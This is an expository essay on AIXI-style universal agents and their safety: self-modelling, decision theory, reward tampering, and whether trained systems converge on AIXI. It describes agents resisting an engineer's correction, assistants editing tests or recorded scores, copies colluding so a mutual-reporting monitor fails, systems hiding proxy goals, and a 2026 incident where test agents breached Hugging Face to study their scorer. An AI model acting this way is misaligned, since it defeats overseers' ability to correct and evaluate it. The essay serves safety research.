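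AIXI's hypotheses already include programs that stop printing, which Martin and colleagues interpret as death, and programs that print black images and zero rewards forever. Whether the agent avoids destroying itself depends on how much weight it gives these hypotheses. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.8 per step and has 1,000 steps left. It gives 1% weight to the hypothesis that smashing its case would uncover its camera and raise the reward to 1 per step, and weight d to the hypothesis that smashing the case would end all reward. Under its remaining hypotheses, smashing the case changes nothing. The expected total reward is 800 if the agent leaves the case alone and 802 − 800d if it smashes the case, so it smashes the case if d is below 0.25%.

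The agent can therefore avoid the anvil without knowing that it is a computer, as long as d is large enough. Bensinger argues that nothing in its experience would make d large, since every bad period it has gone through eventually ended.

### Learning from a magnet

Cole Wyeth proposed a remedy in 2024 that depends on how AIXI treats actions it didn't choose. Suppose AIXI decides to pull the left lever, but an engineer has put a magnet on one of its chips and the arm pulls the right lever instead. The ordinary extension of AIXI records "right" in the history and continues as if someone else had briefly taken control. Wyeth's variant ignores the record of its actions, uses its percepts to work out what it would have chosen at each step, and puts those choices in the history instead.

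| | Ordinary AIXI | Wyeth's variant |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the history | Right | Left |
| What the camera shows | The arm pulls right | The arm pulls right |
| What a hypothesis has to explain | What the right lever does | Why choosing "left" moved the arm to the right |

To explain the second history, a program needs a rule for how the magnet changes the agent's actions. After several such harmless tests, an agent with a good model of physics might infer that a crushed chip would change all its later actions, which would give it a reason to avoid the anvil.

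Suppose the world changes the agent's actions according to a rule f. Wyeth proves that this variant then receives exactly as much reward in an environment μ as ordinary AIXI would in an environment that combines μ and f. If f is computable, that combined environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, so the agent can learn about damage in the same way it learns about the rest of its environment.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent will generalize from a magnet to an anvil, because that depends on its prior. Someone also has to run the harmless tests before the agent gets near anything dangerous. A real program could only approximate AIXI's choices. With more computing power, it might recompute its past actions, find that some were poor, and treat them as corrupted. Wyeth thinks such a program might seek more computing power to prevent this "corruption", but he hasn't been able to prove it.

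Wyeth has also answered two other objections. Paul Christiano argued that AIXI would discover that a physical computer explains all its actions, and conclude that its choices have no effect. Wyeth replies that AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, so they need no extra bits to explain them. A hypothesis under which no choice matters also adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it can't change which action is best. This seems to answer Christiano's objection.

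The other objection came from Nate Soares. Someone who can read an agent's code might offer it a deal only if the code commits it to keeping its side, but AIXI can't represent a world that responds to its code rather than its actions. Wyeth answers that AIXI has no code, since no program can compute it, and that a practical version could treat some of its own thoughts as actions, much as people direct their attention. He also thinks such situations almost never occur. This last claim is less convincing for machines than for people, because whoever predicts an AI may have its source code, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015).

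Wyeth first claimed to rebut nearly every criticism of AIXI, but later called that a drastic overstatement. He agrees that AIXI is not a model of a self-improving agent. He still expects a small modification to AIXI to be enough for most purposes, because people believed for thousands of years that the soul was separate from the body and mostly managed fine.

### Agents that can predict one another

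The missing-hypothesis problem also appears in game theory. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If both could predict each other's next move with certainty, both would win every round, which is impossible. At least one player must therefore fail to predict the other with certainty.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. They called this weight a grain of truth. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The set of all computable strategies doesn't meet this requirement for AIXI, because AIXI's own strategy is not computable.

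A reflective oracle solves this problem. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

Consider a program that queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 if the oracle always returned yes, and always output 1 if it always returned no. But if the oracle returns yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

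*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the set. It proves two main results about convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy.

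- If the players know the game and play it repeatedly, Bayesian players converge to such an equilibrium.
- If they don't know the game, players that use Thompson sampling still converge to one in any computable game.

An earlier version, published in 2016, covered unknown games but did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new paper's strategies are also limit-computable.

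An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players or for anyone else. Thompson sampling also explores enough to be dangerous in a world with traps, as Cohen and colleagues showed in their work on curiosity. The theory assumes that all the players use the same reflective oracle, but many are possible and there is no obvious reason to prefer one.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism takes a different approach, which doesn't require any hypothesis to describe the world completely. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability to every possible sequence of percepts. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such probability distributions, and it doesn't specify which of them is true. For example, it might include every world in which a certain lever pays 0.6, whatever else happens. In its simplest form, the agent chooses the policy π with the highest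 value of

Σ over hypotheses H of w(H) · min over environments μ in H of V(μ, π)

Each hypothesis therefore counts for the worst result that it allows. The Choquet integral treats missing probability in the same way.

Suppose a robot shares a house with a second robot that is too complicated for it to model. Working alone earns the first robot 0.6 per step whatever the second does, and working together earns it between 0.2 and 0.9, depending on the second. If the first robot has a single hypothesis, a set containing all these possibilities, it values working together at the worst case, 0.2, and so works alone. This guarantees it 0.6 per step if the truth is anywhere in the set, even without an accurate model of the second robot.

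The drawback is that the robot may turn down cooperation that would have earned 0.9. A hypothesis that allows too many possibilities also guarantees little, and one that allows every possibility is always true but useless. Traps also remain a problem.

In 2021, Kosoy extended the framework to agents that are part of the world. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes the physical world and which programs it runs, including the agent's own. Utility depends on which programs are running rather than on the agent's percepts. Kosoy recommends this partly as a defence against malign priors, since the hypotheses no longer start from data from one particular camera. But in its original form, the theory requires that running an additional program never lowers utility, so the agent could not regard a simulated mind in agony as worse than no mind at all.

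### An agent that predicts its own actions

An agent can also predict its own actions. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues describe Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. At each step, it predicts how it will act later and takes the action that looks best given that prediction, so it doesn't search the whole planning tree. This approach requires the policies it considers to include an optimal one, a condition that reflective oracles can meet.

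*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a more direct version called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, including the agent's actions. In one simple environment, each percept copies the latest action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor fails to learn even this rule. Such a sequence has to be uncomputable, but AIXI-style agents are uncomputable too, so their own actions might cause the failure.

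Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one solves this problem for every deterministic environment. It is an open question whether this also works for random ones. Wyeth and Hutter also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the bad sequences. They prefer the version with reflective oracles, in which the agent's hypotheses include the process that produces its actions. But that agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

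Unlike AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions can learn from choosing one. In the two-lever example, the hypothesis that the right lever pays has a weight of 0.2. Suppose a self-predicting agent expects to pull right with probability 0.9 if the lever pays and 0.1 if it doesn't. Before it pulls either lever, considering pulling right raises the weight to 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The agent then needs a rule for whether to use this evidence. Evidential decision theory uses it, and causal decision theory ignores it. If s is a hidden fact about the world, a an action and e its outcome, the two rules predict

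evidential: P(e | a) = Σ over s of P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ over s of P(e | s, a) · P(s)

Everitt and colleagues compare the rules with an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents have the parasite, which lowers their utility by 10. Petting a kitten raises it by 1. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time, but petting can't cause an infection.

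| Rule | Value of petting | Value of not petting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.8 · (−9) + 0.2 · 1 = −7 | 0.2 · (−10) = −2 | Don't pet |
| Causal | 0.5 · (−9) + 0.5 · 1 = −4 | 0.5 · (−10) = −5 | Pet |

The causal agent does better here, because refusing the kitten doesn't cure the agent. But the evidential agent does better in Newcomb's problem. There, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. The evidential agent takes only the closed box and usually finds the million. The causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them, and usually gets a thousand.

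For agents that act repeatedly, Everitt and colleagues find one natural causal rule but two evidential ones, because an evidential agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Suppose an agent can first pay a doctor 4 units to remove any parasite, and may meet a kitten later if it doesn't go. An agent that considers only its next action values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, which is worse than paying 4, so it goes. An agent that considers its whole policy already plans not to pet any kitten and takes this plan as a sign of health. It values skipping the doctor at about −3.5, so it stays at home. A robot might likewise skip a hardware check because it plans to act as undamaged robots do, and takes that plan as evidence that it is undamaged.

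Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer. The causal rule also depends on which uncertainties the designers assign to the hidden fact and which they treat as chance, and there is no general principle for deciding this.

### Copies that cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues favour evidential reasoning for agents that are part of the world. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. The universal prior, which favours shorter descriptions, makes such an agent expect others to resemble it. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000. They prove that under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

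Reflective oracles allow these agents to include themselves among their hypotheses. The agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. Two copies of such an agent can then cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where causal agents would defect.

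That could be bad for people who rely on one copy to watch another, for example by rewarding each of two copies for reporting tampering by the other.

| | Other copy stays silent | Other copy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 3 | 0 |
| Report | 5 | 1 |

Reporting is worth more whatever the other copy does, so two causal agents both report. Suppose instead that an evidential agent thinks the other copy will make the same choice with probability q. Staying silent is worth 3q and reporting is worth 5 − 4q, so the agent stays silent when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies of the same program could easily be that confident, in which case both would stay silent and the designers would learn nothing. So whether a safety scheme that relies on agents informing on one another works may depend on their decision theory.

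### Safety results without the boundary

The warnings from earlier sections are more likely than the guarantees to still apply when the agent is part of the world it models, because a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong and a warning needs only one. A proof about AIXI doesn't automatically apply to an agent with different hypotheses, so the table gives an informal assessment of six results.

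| Result | What it relies on | Without the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A bad prior can hold an agent to a poor policy | The agent sees only the results of what it does | Still a danger |
| A reward maximizer has reason to seize its reward channel | The agent can model the channel | Still a danger, with more parts to seize |
| A realistic agent preserves its goal | It knows which actions will modify it | Holds for those actions, but not for unforeseen damage |
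| A pessimist probably avoids causing new disasters | The true environment is among its hypotheses | Unproved |
| A boxed agent stops seeking power outside its room | Nothing it does can affect its reward through the outside world | Unproved |
| A cautious imitator avoids what its demonstrator would never do | The demonstrator's policy is among its hypotheses | Unproved if the demonstrator responds to the imitator's computation |

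A reflective oracle might restore the realizable setting for the pessimist and the imitator, but their theorems would need new proofs. Those theorems also limit only the actions an agent chooses, not the physical effects of its computation. If an hour of computation overheats a chip and starts a fire, the fire happens whatever action the agent chooses at the end of that hour. Similarly, the sealed room has to block everything the computer emits while it runs, including radio noise as well as the text on its screen.

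Fixing the anvil problem can also make an agent harder to correct. Wyeth's variant learns to avoid anything that changes its actions, including an engineer's correction to its program. If the agent expects 800 units of reward from its present policy and 300 after the correction, it has as much reason to keep the engineer away as to avoid an anvil that would reduce its expected reward by 500. Ordinary AIXI doesn't understand how either event would affect it, so it might let the engineer in, but it might also drop the anvil on itself.

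## What do results about AIXI say about real AI systems?

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then, with rewards, to do tasks well. Since AIXI also combines prediction with reward, some researchers expect capable systems to become more like it. There is a fairly good case that they will come to predict as AIXI does, but a weaker one that they will pursue reward as it does.

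### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

A network can learn to forecast like a Bayesian mixture without storing any hypotheses or their weights. Suppose it trains on weather records, four-fifths from places where it rains on a quarter of days and one-fifth from places where it rains on three-quarters. Among records that start with two wet days, the third day is wet about 60% of the time. Training penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next, so a forecast of about 60% for these records has the lowest average penalty. The two-hypothesis mixture in the first section gave the same forecast after two wet days.

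In principle, this also works for a mixture over all programs. A network that learned to predict the outputs of random programs with the lowest possible penalty would make the same predictions as Solomonoff's M. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on such data in 2024, and *From AGI to ASI* cites their work as a reason to think training could in principle reach the universal limit. It also describes pretraining on internet text as an approximation of universal compression that improves with scale.

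A language model's prior depends on what people happened to write, because internet text isn't the output of random programs. That may be an advantage. The choice of universal computer can determine what AIXI does, and *From AGI to ASI* suggests that training on as much data from interesting sources as possible may remedy this.

AIXI's design would add explicit planning to turn the predictor into an agent. According to *From AGI to ASI*, nobody knows how much implicit planning a model learns from reward training. The report calls its arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and compares AIXI with thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine.

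### Does training with rewards make reward the goal?

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but Alex Turner argues that rewards can shape a trained system's behaviour without becoming its goal. In ordinary training, a program uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters, and the network may never receive the reward as an input.

Suppose a coding assistant earned a reward whenever its program passed a set of tests. It might have learned any of three goals, and the table shows what it would do under each if tampering is easier than programming.

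| Goal | Nothing to tamper with | Only the tests are editable | Only the recorded score is editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write working programs | Writes the program | Writes the program | Writes the program |
| Pass the tests | Writes the program | Edits the tests | Writes the program |
| Get a high reward | Writes the program | Edits the tests | Edits the score |

If the tests are good and the assistant had no chance to tamper during training, all three goals earned the same reward, so the rewards can't have favored one over the others. The results about AIXI's reward channel apply directly only to the last row.

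In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth replies that systems will soon receive rewards in a fuller sense. Developers want systems that can work on tasks for weeks and keep learning during deployment. Training could then update a system many times within one task, and a competent system could probably tell from the updates how well it was doing. Developers might also find it useful to show it the rewards directly.

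That would make the reward an input, as it is for AIXI, but the system might still pursue something else. Wyeth considers three ways this could happen:

1. After deployment, rewards no longer change the network as they did in training, so whatever it learned to optimize no longer makes sense.
2. A much more capable system reflects on itself and stops caring about reward. It keeps earning reward to avoid correction until it has a chance to act freely.
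3. The system always pursued a proxy, which matched the reward until something changed, such as the year.

Wyeth now takes the last two less seriously. Training rewards a system across a very wide range of tasks and conditions, and networks are dangerous only because they generalize well. He asks why a new year would break the system's goal without also breaking its abilities.

I think abilities and goals get different feedback. An assistant with false beliefs about programming will fail at its work whatever its goal is, but one whose goal is to pass the tests can work well, and nothing will distinguish it from an assistant with the intended goal until someone leaves the tests unprotected. Wyeth's argument is stronger if training continues after deployment, because training will then push a system to change a proxy goal that starts to reduce its reward. Even so, a system that understood this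 could protect its proxy goal by earning the reward anyway.

Wyeth says he is still confused about parts of this question. He also points out that a system would be dangerous by default whether it pursued reward or a proxy, and that research on AIXI addresses the problems that remain if it pursues reward.

### From separate parts to a single policy

Another objection, which Wyeth concedes, is that reward training produces a policy with no separate planner for designers to inspect. Before reward training, a language model at least gives explicit probabilities for what comes next in a text.

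Early approximations of AIXI did have a separate predictor and planner. The best known is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It predicts with context tree weighting, a fast way to average over many models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of working through all of them.

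One of the test games in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) is rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, which plays rock again if it has just won with rock and otherwise plays at random. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1. Against random play, every choice has an expected score of 0, but scissors loses to rock a third of the time, and the agent can then win the next round with paper. An agent that plans two rounds ahead therefore always plays scissors against random play, and averages 1/4 of a point per round. An agent that looks only one round ahead has no reason to prefer scissors, and averages 1/10 if it chooses at random whenever the opponent does.

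For this game, MC-AIXI-CTW predicted from the last 32 bits of its history and planned four steps ahead, sampling 200 futures for each decision. A predictor like that can't represent a camera or the computer that supplies its reward, so its success at such games is weak evidence about whether a more capable agent would tamper with either device.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the first experiments with several variants of AIXI, including Thompson sampling and knowledge-seeking agents. The agents moved around small grids, losing 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. Some tiles gave 100 points with a fixed probability. Even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to store as separate hypotheses, so one version of the agents got a map and was uncertain only about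 where the rewards were. That left 36 hypotheses. Aslanides and colleagues stress that these algorithms model rational behaviour and are not meant to be practical.

Later designs, such as Self-AIXI in 2023, rely more on the predictor. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts its own return, the discounted sum of its next H rewards, without a model of its environment. At each step, it forecasts the return for every available action and takes the action with the highest forecast, except that with a small probability τ it explores at random.

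AIQI learns to make these forecasts from its past returns, but each return is known only after a delay. If H is 4, the return from step 10 includes the reward at step 13. AIQI can therefore use four predictors in turn, each learning from every fourth return. At step 14, the current predictor has the complete returns from steps 2, 6 and 10.

Kim and Lee prove that for any margin ε, designers can choose AIQI's settings so that its expected future reward eventually stays within ε of the best possible. The proof requires each predictor's hypotheses to include the true probabilities of AIQI's own returns, a condition that reflective oracles can meet. They use the same methods to prove a similar result for a version of Self-AIXI that explores, without some strong assumptions in the original Self-AIXI proof.

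So an agent can come close to maximizing reward without containing a world model or a planner. This weakens the objection that results about AIXI can't apply to trained policies. But it is a problem for several of the proposed repairs, which rely on hypotheses about the world that AIQI doesn't have. Pessimistic agents compare such hypotheses, and Mennen's utility function scores events inside them.

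AIQI also never stops exploring at random, so it is dangerous in a world with traps, like the asymptotically optimal agents described earlier.

Two agents that both nearly maximize reward can learn different things from the same records. Suppose the reward is 1 for doing every step of a job correctly, 0 for starting it and making a mistake, and 0.3 for skipping it. A person who previously did the job succeeded in 15% of attempts. From a long enough record, AIXI could learn which steps are correct and then do the job itself. AIQI would learn that starting the job returns 0.15 on average, so it would skip it. Kim and Lee use an environment like this to prove that AIQI may do badly after learning from someone else's behaviour, even where AIXI would do well. AIQI would improve only with its own experience. "Becoming more like AIXI" could therefore mean several things, especially for systems that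 start by learning from human records.

### What "eventually" leaves open

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth accepts that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, "at best". The theorems usually leave out constants, which can matter a great deal. In the magic box example, if the channel hypothesis needs 20 extra bits, a test is worthwhile only for an agent with at least about six days ahead of it. If the hypothesis needs 30 extra bits, the agent must have about 17 years. Choosing a different programming language could easily add those 10 bits. The theory therefore explains what makes tampering attractive, but can't predict when a particular system will try it.

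Wyeth hopes to transfer only guarantees that survive errors of this size. He doubts that any method of teaching an agent human values would survive them, because the agent would probably learn the wrong values. He has more confidence in a corrigible system that does little damage while it repeatedly asks people what they want.

He also suggests practical counterparts to the parts of a safe AIXI-style agent. Developers might make a system short-sighted by training it only on short-term feedback. They might make it pessimistic by having it detect unfamiliar situations, perhaps by comparing several expert networks. No theorem covers the networks they would use.

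### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

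Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the instructions said that other methods would fail. The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI systems classified 97 of the agents as interested in the scorer. They judged that this interest was the main motive for about 60, and that about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

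This resembles the first step of the reward-tampering argument, in which an agent investigates what produces its reward. The agents even acted on a detailed but incorrect theory of the scorer. They believed it would check how they had reached their answers, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer didn't, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had.

Other behaviour fits AIXI less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own reward might do this if it had nothing to lose, and some of these agents believed the scorer would reject them anyway. But many also shared discoveries that couldn't help with their own tasks, and they often mentioned helping their "peers" in their reasoning. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in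 certain cases, which could explain some of this behaviour.

The evidence doesn't determine which goal in the coding assistant's table these agents had, because an agent whose goal is to pass a test and one whose goal is a high reward both have reason to study the scorer. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, and they had no time to check the classifications of motive carefully. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The sample also included only agents that had joined the attack, so it can't show how often agents in ordinary use behave like this. The incident is good evidence that trained systems can go against their instructions and put great effort into influencing an evaluation, but weak evidence that they are converging on AIXI.

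### What AIXI Labs plans to test

AIXI Labs is a non-profit in London. Its core team is Cole Wyeth (founder and executive director), Marcus Hutter (research director) and Aram Ebtekar (founding research scientist). Its funders include the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute.

In its announcement, AIXI Labs says it believes that agents trained with rewards over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It adds that this claim still needs to be made more rigorous. Open questions include how limits on computing power affect a system's preference for simple hypotheses, and how agents reason about themselves as they improve.

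The critic who called alignment an assistance game found it plausible that theorists can define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to think that the systems developers actually train will follow such a series. AIQI supports only the first claim.

A job advertisement from AIXI Labs describes experiments that could bear on the second. The organization wants to test whether agents based on language models become deceptive or seek power under the conditions where the theory predicts they will. It also plans to build safety measures from its theoretical work and report where they fail. The advertisement says the person hired will help build the capacity for such experiments "essentially from scratch".

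One possible test system is MC-AIXI-LLM, in which a language model would propose the possible actions and write programs that represent hypotheses about the reward. A reader of the announcement suggested this design, and the organization replied that it already had roughly the same idea. Such an agent would have separate parts, like MC-AIXI-CTW, but it could consider hypotheses about cameras and computers.

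Other readers worried that this research could help someone build a dangerous agent. AIXI Labs answered that it won't advocate training language models to be more like AIXI, and would if anything argue against it. One of its members conceded that the worry has some basis, since a startup called Q Labs wants to create AIXI.

The most useful experiment for finding out whether reward becomes the goal might be the one in the last column of the coding assistant's table. Researchers could train agents on longer and longer tasks, then let them edit the recorded score but not the tests. If more agents edited the score as the tasks grew longer, that would support the convergence claim. If few did, the result would be harder to interpret, because an agent that suspected it was being evaluated might leave the score alone to avoid being caught.
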